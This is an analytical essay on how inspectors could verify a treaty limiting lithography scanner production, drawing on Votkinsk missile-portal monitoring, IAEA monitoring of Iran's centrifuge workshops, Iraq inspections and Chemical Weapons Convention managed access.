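At Votkinsk, each canister held one missile. A scanner would leave the factory in multiple crates, mixed with others holding ordinary parts, upgrades, and spares for machines already in fabs. Inspectors at the gate would never see a whole scanner, so they need to choose a module to count in its place.

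The module should be present in every scanner in a fixed number, hard to make elsewhere, easy to recognize and rarely shipped for any other reason, though no module meets all of these criteria perfectly.

| Module | Number per scanner | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | One lens, or one set of mirrors for EUV | Hardest module to make or replace | Spares also leave the factory |
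| Main frame | One | Large, and rarely needed as a spare | Easier to copy than a lens |
| Wafer stage | One or two, depending on the design | Distinctive precision machinery | Also leaves as a spare or an upgrade |
| Light source | One | No scanner works without it | May go straight from its maker to the fab |
| Pumps, cabinets, cables | Many | – | Look like ordinary industrial equipment |

The projection lens, already the best part to list in the registry, is also the best part to count at the gate, with the frame as a cross-check. If inspectors see 20 lenses and 20 frames leave in a year, the factory has probably shipped 20 scanners. A 21st lens might be a spare, so the treaty needs a rule for spares. The simplest rule would let a spare lens leave only after a defective one had come back. A factory that wanted to send spares in advance could register each one at a named fab, where inspectors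 could check that it was still on the shelf.

Inspectors should also count the lenses that enter the factory. If 24 go in and 20 come out, four should still be inside. The INF rules covered only what left a missile plant, but the camera that the United States proposed for Votkinsk in 2009 would have tracked railcars in both directions.

A size rule would still help, but it would exclude fewer shipments than at Magna. The limit would have to be the size of a bare projection lens, which is much smaller than a missile stage, so crates of many other parts would exceed it. The builder could take the lens apart to get under the limit, but reassembling and realigning it elsewhere would be slow and might ruin it.

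Opening the crates is also difficult, because dust can damage the optics. The portals at Votkinsk and Magna each had a building where inspectors could examine cargo out of the weather, but a scanner factory would need a cleanroom for these inspections. Alternatively, inspectors could watch workers pack the lens inside the factory, seal the crate themselves, and check only the seal at the gate. This would be quicker, but it would take the inspectors further into the plant than the INF Treaty allowed.

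### How many crates to open

Missile inspectors could check every vehicle and container above the size limit. A scanner factory may object to that much unpacking, and the inspectors might settle for opening a random sample. If they open each crate with probability p, and a hidden tool fills k crates that they would recognize as parts of an undeclared scanner, their chance of opening at least one is:

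Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the inspectors open one crate in ten, so p is 0.1, and the hidden tool fills 40 recognizable crates. The chance of missing all of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the chance of detection is about 98.5%. If only three crates are recognizable, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

| Recognizable crates | Detection if 1 in 10 is opened | Detection if 1 in 4 is opened | Detection if 1 in 2 is opened | Share to open for 95% detection |
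|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 27% | 58% | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 94% | 99.9% | 26% |
| 40 | 98.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 7% |

The number of recognizable crates is uncertain, and the builder could influence it. A box of cables would not be evidence of a hidden scanner. A wafer stage is easy to recognize, but the builder could declare it as a spare, and it might really be one. To hide a scanner, a factory would ship as much of it as possible as spares and upgrades, which might leave only the crates for the lens, the frame and one or two other parts looking suspicious. The row for three crates is therefore more realistic than the row for 40.

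Spreading the crates over a year would not help the factory, because the chance of detection depends on how many recognizable crates pass the gate, not when. With three recognizable crates per tool and one crate in ten opened, the chance of detecting at least one tool rises to 79% if the state hides five tools and 96% if it hides ten. The Senate report makes the same point about missile inspections, where confidence grew with the number of inspections and the scale of the cheating.

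These figures apply only if the inspectors choose the crates themselves, at the last moment, and recognize what they find. If the host could predict or influence the choice, the chance of detection would be lower.

The inspectors' workload depends on how many machines the factory makes. If an immersion scanner fills 100 crates, a factory that makes 20 a year ships 2,000 crates, or about 38 a week, and inspectors who sample one in ten would open about four. On the same assumption, ASML's 179 EUV and immersion machines in 2025 would fill about 344 crates a week. Inspectors would then open at least 34 a week, since EUV machines fill more crates than immersion scanners and this count excludes any spares.

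Sampling alone is too weak for the crates that matter most. A better rule would have inspectors check every crate large and heavy enough to hold a projection lens, and sample the rest. If 15 of a scanner's 100 crates were that large and heavy, the smaller factory would send out about six of them a week. A team much smaller than thirty inspectors could check that many.

### Cameras in the integration and test halls

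Inspectors could also use a camera in each test bay to count complete scanners before the factory takes them apart for shipping. They would then not have to work out which crates belonged together or whether a lens was a spare.

Monitoring with cameras in the halls could also tolerate breakdowns better than monitoring at the gate. A truck passes through a gate in minutes, so a lens could leave unnoticed during an hour without a working camera or a guard. If a scanner spends four months in a test bay and a camera takes one picture an hour, it will appear in about 2,900 pictures. A fault lasting a day or two would not break the continuity of knowledge, because no one could assemble, test and crate a scanner in that time.

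Cameras in the declared assembly halls would miss an extra scanner assembled in a storage building across the yard, but the scanner's lens would still have to leave through the gate. The cameras would also record how the builder aligns and tests its machines, which is likely to be among its most valuable secrets. Under the INF protocol, monitoring equipment stood outside the plant's perimeter. START's list of portal equipment, in the U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, includes television cameras for the portal but not for the assembly halls.

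The two methods work best together. Suppose that over a year 21 lenses enter the factory, the cameras record 20 finished scanners, and 21 lenses leave. The factory may have sent out one spare lens, or it may have built a scanner out of the cameras' sight. Inspectors would know which lens to ask about and could visit the fab that was supposed to have received it. If they monitored only the gate, they would have to rely on the factory's own count of finished scanners.

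If a treaty could use only one method, monitoring the gate would be better than monitoring the halls. It covers every building on the site, reveals less about how the tools work and has a 21-year record. Monitoring the halls might suit a small factory whose owner would rather accept two or three cameras than a permanent foreign team. But Russia refused even a single camera at a rail exit, so a host might not find cameras easier to accept.

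### A second factory

Inspectors at one factory's gate cannot count what leaves another factory. This mattered less at Votkinsk because, according to The Washington Times, Russia built all its intercontinental missiles there. A state that wanted hidden scanners could build them at a site with no inspectors, and the count at its declared factory would still be correct every year.

Monitoring would still make the state's task harder. Instead of diverting a finished scanner from an existing production line, the state would need a second set of assembly halls, test equipment and experienced engineers, as well as a supply of lenses that inspectors did not know about. If the declared factory and the hidden one used the same lens maker, a second gate at the lens maker's plant could expose the hidden factory, because some lenses would leave for an undeclared address. That gate would fail if the state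 also had a second lens maker, which would be very difficult for China at present.

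## What happened when inspectors monitored Iran's centrifuge workshops

Votkinsk and Magna made missiles, whereas a scanner factory makes production equipment. The closest precedent for monitoring such a factory comes from Iran. From 2016 to 2021, IAEA inspectors monitored the workshops where Iran made parts for gas centrifuges. The system worked until Iran stopped it, and the IAEA says it will never be able to reconstruct what the workshops made afterwards.

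### Why the deal covered parts as well as plants

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, a lighter form that most power reactors and all uranium bombs need in higher concentrations. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier form drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas so little, an enrichment plant connects many of them in cascades. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports 125 cascades in Iran in early June 2025, with more than 20,000 centrifuges, or about 160 in each cascade.

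A centrifuge spins a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor tube. Some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Both parts are hard to make, and a centrifuge cannot work without a rotor. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can count the centrifuges installed there, but not those sent elsewhere. If they can account for every rotor tube, a state that wants a secret enrichment plant also needs a secret workshop to make the tubes. In much the same way, if inspectors could account for every projection lens, a state that wanted a secret fab would also need a secret lens factory.

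Iran and six other countries agreed to the nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. The deal, which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, required Iran to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and then report every change. Inspectors could count and number these parts. Iran also had to declare every place that made them, along with three kinds of equipment: flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin tubes; filament-winding machines, which make tubes from fibre; and mandrels, the cores around which both machines work. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously with cameras and seals.

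Monitoring the workshops went further up the supply chain than counting finished centrifuges. The equivalent for lithography would be to put cameras on the machines that polish a scanner's lenses.

The deal also limited production. When an older centrifuge failed, Iran had to replace it one for one from existing stock, after the agency had confirmed the failure. It could make more of that model only if the stock fell to 500 or below. From the end of the eighth year, it could build as many as 200 a year of each of two advanced models, at first without rotors. The one-for-one rule is a useful precedent for spare lenses for lithography tools.

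Inspectors were to monitor rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years, twice as long as Iran's main enrichment plant was to be limited to 5,060 centrifuges. Other governments would therefore still have known how many centrifuges Iran was making once it could install more. The IAEA estimated in 2025 that all its monitoring under the deal and the Additional Protocol would cost €10.4 million a year, about 3% of the price of ASML's most expensive machine.

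### How the monitoring stopped

The deal took effect in January 2016, and President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept to the main limits for more than a year after that, according to Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025). From May 2019, Iran abandoned its commitments step by step. On February 23, 2021, it stopped carrying out the rest, including the monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows. That monitoring had lasted a quarter of its intended term.

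At first, the cameras stayed in place under a temporary arrangement. Iran kept them running and stored the recordings, which the agency was to receive later. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) explains that the cameras needed new memory cards and batteries at least every three months. The arrangement lapsed on June 24, 2021, and the next service, due by August 24, did not take place on time.

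An explosion in June 2021 damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, northwest of Tehran. Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021) reports that Iran at first suggested it had foiled a sabotage plot, but satellite images showed pieces of the roof missing. Iran blames Israel for sabotage at its nuclear sites.

The agency had four cameras at Karaj. When inspectors saw them again on September 4, one had been destroyed, another was badly damaged and two appeared intact. The recording unit and storage medium from the destroyed camera were missing. The agency recovered data from the other three but placed it under seal without examining it. It asked Iran to find the missing pieces and explain their absence.

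The blast might have destroyed the recording, or someone might have removed it. Inspectors could not tell which, because the only copy was in the workshop. Any camera that stores its pictures at the site has this weakness, even if the host is honest.

On September 12, Iran agreed to let the agency service its equipment and reinstall cameras at Karaj, but still withheld everything recorded since February. Iran then moved production elsewhere. According to Crisis Group, a think tank that studies armed conflicts, it took the machines from Karaj to Natanz, the site of its main enrichment plant. Inspectors knew the machines were not running because the agency's seals were still on them. But the agency could not confirm whether a workshop at Isfahan had begun making centrifuge parts, because Iran had the recordings. The seals were more useful than the cameras because inspectors could check them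 in person.

By April 2022, ten months after the explosion at Karaj, Iran had a new underground workshop at Natanz. Gambrell (2022) reported in *UN Watchdog Installs New Cameras At Iran Centrifuge Workshop* that the agency had installed monitoring equipment there and unsealed the machines. Iranian officials said that production would begin immediately and that they would keep the data until the parties agreed to restore the deal.

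In June 2022, Iran removed all the equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, "which it will not be possible to restore". Even all the surviving recordings would cover only the period before the cameras were removed, with possible gaps from missed servicing and the explosion. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at known sites, but they could not work out from that how many Iran had made.

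### The trucks at Fordow

Inspectors saw the consequences in 2024 at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain south of Tehran. Iran had told the agency it would install hundreds more of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges there, and inspectors watched trucks bring them in. An official familiar with the monitoring told Reuters that the inspectors did not know where the machines had come from.

Iran had declared the new centrifuges, and inspectors could count them as they were installed. In terms of the tool balance, inspectors knew that roughly 20,000 machines were installed at declared plants, but not how many Iran had produced or kept in stock. They therefore could not tell how many other centrifuges existed.

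| Period | Monitoring of the workshops | What inspectors could learn about new centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declarations, counts, seals and cameras | How many Iran made at declared workshops, and where they went |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Cameras running with interruptions; Iran keeps the recordings | Whether sealed machines were idle, and what arrived at enrichment plants |
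| June 2022 to June 2025 | None | What arrived at enrichment plants |
| Since June 2025 | None | Nothing from inspections |

The last row of the table begins with Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, which the United States joined on June 22. Using satellite images, the IAEA found that the attacks had destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges and its ability to make more.

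The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Inspectors had counted the installed centrifuges days or weeks before the attacks, but for more than four years they had been unable to verify what the workshops were making. Any workshop Iran set up in that time might not have been on anyone's list of targets. Centrifuges in storage could also have survived. The Institute for Science and International Security's later *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild the whole process, from making parts to enriching uranium.

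Attempts to bring inspectors back have mostly failed. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void that November. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* points out that Trump justified the attack partly by citing uncertainty about the nuclear programme. Iran's secrecy about its workshops may therefore have harmed Iran too, although the uncertainty about its enriched uranium was probably more important.

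In June 2026, the IAEA told member states in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that it could not provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges, or on whether Iran was still making them. Later that month, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding. American leaders said inspectors would return, but Iran's foreign ministry said it had not agreed to this, according to *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed — Urgently* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank.

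IAEA inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites by November 13, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks, and that it worried about the confidentiality of what inspectors learned. Since June 2025, the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant.

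If inspectors return, they will need a new baseline. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group told Reuters in 2025 that establishing one might take months. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought the baseline would depend partly on Iran's cooperation and might still be incomplete. Both spoke before the attacks, which have made the job harder by destroying equipment and perhaps records.

### Machine tools in Iraq

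Iraq had even less choice about monitoring than Iran. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council then approved plans to monitor Iraqi industry indefinitely. Iraq had to declare dual-use equipment, including precision machine tools that could make either civilian goods or parts for centrifuges and missiles. Inspectors tagged important machines, put cameras at some sites and visited without notice. From 1996, countries that sold listed equipment to Iraq also had to notify the UN, which gave inspectors a record that did not come from the Iraqi government.

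Machine tools are harder to monitor than scanners in that inspectors have to establish what a tool is making as well as where it is. A lathe in its declared place may make pump parts one week and missile parts the next. At a scanner factory, inspectors would mostly need to know how many machines it makes and where they go, and inspectors at the fabs could check what the scanners print.

Iraq resisted monitoring even though it was a defeated country under sanctions, and did not accept the monitoring plans until November 1993. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no revived nuclear weapons programme, so the loss of monitoring had not led to what many governments feared. But in October 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed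 ElBaradei, told the Security Council that precision machines the agency had once monitored had disappeared from Iraqi sites after the invasion.

Inspectors in Iraq had wider powers than those in Iran but did not keep them longer. They had a permanent presence in Iraq from 1994 to 1998, while workshop monitoring in Iran lasted five years. Force can evidently secure more access for inspectors without making that access last longer.

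### Where the comparison with scanners holds

The strongest lesson for a tool factory is that the inspected country should not hold the only recordings. Iran's cameras stayed up for 16 months after the agency lost access to their footage, and the agency learned almost nothing from them. A lithography treaty should have cameras send encrypted pictures out of the country at least daily, with a second copy under seal at the factory. If the pictures stopped, inspectors should have the right to enter within days, soon enough to find any scanner that was in a test bay when the cameras failed.

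A longer gap would leave an uncertainty that grows with the factory's output:

Largest number of unseen tools = tools the factory can make per year × length of the gap in years

The table applies this formula to gaps as long as those in Iran, using the outputs that Aishengna reportedly plans for 2026 and 2027.

| Length of gap | What lasted that long in Iran | Unseen scanners at 5 a year | Unseen scanners at 20 a year |
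|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Longest safe interval between camera services | 1 | 5 |
| 16 months | Cameras in place, recordings withheld | 7 | 27 |
| 69 months | No workshop data, up to November 2026 | 29 | 115 |

These are upper limits, and inspectors could lower them in ways that were not possible in Iran. They could look for the scanners in declared fabs, match the serial numbers and ask foreign suppliers how many lenses they had sent. Iran made its own rotor tubes, so the agency had no comparable outside record. A state can also store hundreds of centrifuges in a tunnel, whereas 27 working scanners need a large cleanroom and a great deal of other equipment. The IAEA has concluded that it cannot restore its knowledge in Iran, but inspectors may be able to do so for scanners, at least while China still depends on foreign parts.

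The small number of scanners also makes the inspectors' task harder. A single cascade needs about 160 centrifuges, so a missing rotor tube or two hardly matters, but one missing scanner can print so much that a treaty could tolerate almost no error in the count.

Moving a scanner factory would probably take longer than the ten months Iran needed to restart work after Karaj, because the new site would need cleanrooms and test bays and the builder would have to calibrate its equipment again. The treaty should still require inspectors to seal important test equipment before a move and to be present when the builder restarts it. The seals on the Karaj machines show that this can work even during a serious dispute.

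It is less clear how much to infer from the deal's political collapse. Iran alone accepted limits and inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions, Iran could retaliate by shutting out the inspectors without losing information about anyone else. Under an AI treaty that bound all its parties, if China switched off the cameras at a scanner factory, the United States could suspend Chinese inspections of American data centres. This would give both sides a reason to continue the monitoring that Iran never had, but only as long as each valued what it learned from the other. Russia suspended New START even though doing so meant giving up its own inspections in the United States.

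## How intrusive this would be for a strategic industrial program

Whether a host keeps inspectors or shuts them out, as Iran and Russia did, depends partly on how much their presence harms the host. A measure can be intrusive in several ways, and it can be harmless in one respect and very damaging in another. For example, a shipment notice shows other governments which fab is about to receive a scanner, but reveals nothing about how the scanner works.

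### Seven kinds of cost

Monitoring can reveal that a site exists, how many tools it makes, where its engineers are having trouble, who supplies its parts, and how its machines work. Other governments may use this information to impose sanctions, spy on the factory, or attack it. Inspections also slow the work, because engineers must stop to cover sensitive items, answer questions, or wait for a crate to pass the gate.

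A state can give away its technical troubles without describing its technology at all. In a factory that runs steadily, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the time it takes to build a tool:

Average build time in months = 12 × unfinished tools ÷ tools finished per year

A full production declaration would include both the number of scanners a factory finishes each year and the number still unfinished, from which a rival could calculate the average build time. If a factory finishes 20 scanners a year and usually has 10 unfinished, each takes about six months to build. If the number unfinished rises to 15 while output stays at 20, the build time has risen to nine months, and the rival knows that something is causing delays. If most of the unfinished scanners have no lens number in the registry, the rival can also guess that the factory is waiting for lenses.

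The table rates five measures by what each would add if the treaty already included the ones above it. The ratings assume an honest host that covers nothing up. They are rough judgements, since nobody has yet monitored a lithography factory.

| Measure | Site | Output | Weaknesses | Suppliers | Designs | Sanctions, spying, attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual declaration | High | High | Medium | High | None | High | Low |
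| Shipment notice | None | Medium | Low | None | None | Medium | Low |
| Periodic visit | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Gate monitoring | None | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Cameras in assembly halls | None | Low | High | Low | High | High | Low |

The annual declaration would expose a secretive state more than any other measure. It would give the factory's address, owner and output, and the serial numbers in the registry would provide good evidence of where the lenses came from. Inspectors at the gate would then learn little more about an honest host's output, because they would only confirm a figure that other governments already had.

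Visits and cameras would put a different set of secrets at risk. An inspector in a test hall could read the makers' labels on pumps and lasers and could see, for example, that three of six bays hold machines with their panels off. A camera there would record the order in which engineers align the optics and how often they start again.

### What China keeps secret

Outsiders know a fair amount about China's immersion scanners, although China says very little about them. Aishengna discloses nothing about itself, but corporate records list its address, shareholders and registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion). The Straits Times, citing The Information, names SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the chipmakers due to receive the first machines. DIGITIMES says experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, reportedly guide the work.

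The EUV project in Shenzhen is far more secretive. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), one engineer recruited from ASML received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases, and had instructions to use their false names. The government had classified the project, and nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the staff were building or that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, keeps its teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing. Its chip staff often sleep on site during the working week, and those with more sensitive tasks have limited access to phones.

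Under the completion rule, China would have to declare this laboratory once it had the main parts together. Reuters has already revealed that the laboratory exists, but a declaration would add an exact address and an official admission. Staff interviews are a useful way to look for undeclared tools, but they would be especially unwelcome. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, so a former ASML employee working under an alias has good reason to avoid foreign officials. Inspectors could reduce this problem by identifying staff only by number.

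Cameras would be less of a change for the Chinese programme. Around 100 recent graduates already work there taking apart and reassembling components from EUV and DUV machines, with a camera filming each desk. China would object mainly to foreigners seeing the footage.

The secrecy leads outsiders to both overestimate and underestimate China's progress in lithography. According to Tom's Hardware, an SMEE shareholder claimed in late 2023 that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then later retracted the claim. In December 2025, the press reported a government contract as a lithography breakthrough, but it was for a much older type of tool. Conversely, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) estimated in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips. Eight months later, Aishengna had reportedly delivered five immersion machines,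 though with many foreign parts. Official figures would clear up much of this confusion, but Beijing may prefer that it continue.

Output figures can also move markets. ASML's shares fell 8% after The Information's July report on Chinese production plans. An inspector who knew the true output a day before everyone else could make a lot of money by trading on it.

### How officials could use the data for export controls

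China would probably worry most that foreign governments would use its declarations to tighten export controls. The United States has already used data from other toolmakers in a similar way. Five leading makers of chip equipment, including ASML, gave information about their sales to the House Select Committee on the CCP for its investigation *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025. The committee learned that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, or 39% of their revenue. It also found signs that the American company Lam Research had moved some sales from restricted Chinese customers to newer firms, which Washington restricted only later.

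The investigation led to nine recommendations, including a ban on sales of older immersion scanners to all of China and restrictions on the components that Chinese companies need to build their own equipment. Many of the committee's main findings are combined totals and percentages, so aggregated data can still help people who write export controls.

A Chinese declaration would be even more useful to American officials, since it would cover the companies they know least about. McGuire testified that the United States had put most Chinese equipment makers on its Entity List, which blocks their access to American components. Allied governments had no comparable restriction, apart from controls on components specially designed for certain advanced tools. If a registry showed which foreign lens or laser was in each Chinese scanner, American officials would know which part to ask Germany or Japan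 to withhold.

Officials could use the declared output figures to see whether an export restriction had worked. If Japan stopped selling a certain valve and Chinese production fell from 20 scanners to 8 the following year, they would have strong evidence that China could not replace the valve. Without the declaration, they would have to rely on press reports and intelligence.

Lens serial numbers could also expose dealers. Reuters reports that the EUV project salvages parts from older ASML machines and sometimes buys through chains of intermediaries that hide the final customer. If a Chinese scanner contained a second-hand Zeiss lens, the lens's serial number might lead investigators to the machine it came from, then to the fab that sold that machine, and then to the dealer.

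Even the name of a factory's owner can be sensitive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend American restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. If the rule takes effect, declaring who owns each tool factory would help American officials decide which factories it covers.

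### What Chinese law restricts

Several Chinese laws restrict the release of such information, though the government could authorize it under a treaty. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers secrets about the economy, science and technology if a leak might harm national security. The secrecy authorities decide exactly what these categories include and must adjust the scope as circumstances change. China could therefore declassify its scanner output to declare it.

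Under a separate law, as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), nobody may give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. A company can be fined up to five million yuan if its violation has serious consequences. The same article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined, so an AI treaty could allow them. An international inspectorate may not count as a law-enforcement agency anyway. But the law also provides for controls on sending "important data" abroad, which could well cover daily pictures from an assembly hall.

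The State Council issued the newest rules, which cover supply chains, in April 2026. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes Article 13 as an explicit ban on unauthorized investigations of supply chains within China. *Two Regulations, One Direction*, by the American law firm Steptoe, says the article creates no new ban and only points to existing laws. The wording in Zhong Lun's own translation supports Steptoe's reading, because the article applies to people who break other Chinese laws or rules while collecting supply chain information.

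Even so, these laws would discourage cooperation. An engineer who answered an inspector's question, or a lens maker who handed over a shipping record, might commit an offence unless the government had approved it first. Independent researchers who traced parts through Chinese company records would run a similar risk. A treaty should require each party to change its laws before monitoring starts, so that staff can legally answer inspectors and officials cannot later cite secrecy laws to refuse.

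### What other toolmakers have to lose

ASML would lose little from a declaration, because it already publishes its sales and its main sites are well known. But it guards its designs and methods closely. ASML told Reuters that only select employees can see its EUV information. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was using extensive espionage and recruiting staff from high-tech companies. ASML would therefore have strong reason to keep a Chinese inspector out of its EUV assembly hall.

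It is less clear how much an inspector could learn by looking. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and McGuire says that if one of its mirrors were the size of the Earth, the largest flaw would be less than two centimetres tall. An inspector on a walkway could not see how Zeiss polishes a mirror to that standard. The Shenzhen team struggled with the optics even though it had former ASML engineers and salvaged ASML parts. Former employees and second-hand machines are probably a greater danger to ASML's secrets than inspectors are, especially for immersion scanners, of which China already has hundreds. EUV machines need more protection, since ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer.

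Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983. ASML's 2024 annual report, quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, warns that ASML would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Because the optics leave Zeiss before ASML can finish a machine, counting them at Zeiss's gate would give competitors and investors early warning of a rise or fall in ASML's output. The count would also confirm for any saboteur which building matters most.

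Nikon sells so few immersion scanners that a national total for Japan could reveal the result of a single contract. Tom's Hardware reports that Nikon plans to deliver a new immersion prototype to a major chipmaker by 2027. If a treaty required notice of new prototypes, ASML and Aishengna would learn when it was ready. Chinese declarations could also embarrass Nikon and Canon. Reuters' sources said that the Chinese EUV prototype contains export-restricted components from both companies. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

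For a start-up such as Substrate or Multibeam, a single design may account for most of the company's value. Investors and rivals would want to know whether its prototype can print a usable wafer, and a declaration triggered by the first exposure would help them find out. Substrate's tool count would also reveal how fast it was expanding its own fabs. Stationing inspectors permanently at a company with one machine would make little sense. An annual declaration and an occasional visit should be enough until it builds more.

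### Managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because a chemical plant may have valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. They adopted managed access, which lets the host cover or withhold secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The most detailed rules are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* and cover visits to a site where another state suspects a violation.

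1. The suspicious state names the site and explains its concern. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. No inspector may be a national of either state, though the suspicious state may send an observer.
2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site. When the inspectors reach the site, they watch the exits themselves and may check departing vehicles.
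3. The two sides agree on a boundary. The host can propose a wider one, which takes effect if they still disagree after 72 hours at the site.
4. The host briefs the inspectors and points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. The inspectors then write a plan.
5. The two sides negotiate access to particular places. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings. It may limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
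6. For anything it has covered or closed off, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.
7. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The host sees a draft of the report and can ask the inspectorate to keep unrelated confidential information to itself.

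The host can invoke national security to protect its secrets, but not to conceal a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable is too slow for lithography. At an undeclared site, the host can delay entry until 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, or five days after it learns which site they want to see. The inspectors may not reach the site until 36 hours after they land, so the host alone may be watching the exits for the first two days after it learns the location. It would struggle to remove a whole fab in that time, but it might get a projection lens out. At chemical plants the state has already declared, inspectors should get in within about 39 hours of the host learning the location. A lithography treaty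 should use something like this faster timetable at all sites, declared or not.

There is little evidence of how well these rules work when one government has accused another of cheating. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory", and no state had made one by then. Routine inspections are much more common, and China has hosted hundreds. Guidance from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, says that these also begin with a briefing of up to three hours on access restrictions and confidentiality. The general approach therefore has a long record at ordinary plants.

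### A version for tool factories

Inspectors at a tool factory mainly need to know how many scanners it has finished and where they went, which they can find out without understanding how a scanner works. Before a visit, staff could cover the stages, the alignment sensors and the inside of the optics, and leave only the outline of the frame, the outside of the lens and the serial numbers visible. Inspectors could learn to recognize these visible parts by practising on a retired scanner.

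The treaty should specify the measurements in advance. For example, a scale at the gate could show only whether a crate was heavy enough to contain a projection lens, without displaying its weight. This resembles the chemical test that shows only whether a listed substance is present. Both sides should try out the scale before monitoring begins, to avoid a dispute like the one over X-ray imaging at Votkinsk.

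Choosing the inspectors is harder. Under the chemical rule, a Chinese inspector could not join a visit to ASML that China had requested, but could join one requested by another state. A stricter rule would keep nationals of any country with a toolmaker or a major supplier out of the halls. That would exclude people from China, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States, and with them most of the people who know scanners well. The inspectorate could recruit engineers from fabs in other countries, and bar them from working for a toolmaker for some years afterwards. It would also need a way to punish leaks. NACWC notes that chemical inspectors have diplomatic immunity, so a factory could not simply take a dishonest inspector to court. The head of the inspectorate should be able to waive that immunity.

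Cameras need not take frequent or detailed pictures. If a scanner spends months in a test bay, one picture a day is enough. At ten centimetres per pixel, a four-metre machine would be 40 pixels long, which is enough to show that the bay is occupied but not how engineers align a mirror. The host might try to exploit the low resolution by removing a finished scanner and leaving an empty frame in its place. To detect this, inspectors would have to find the scanner's lens as it left through the gate.

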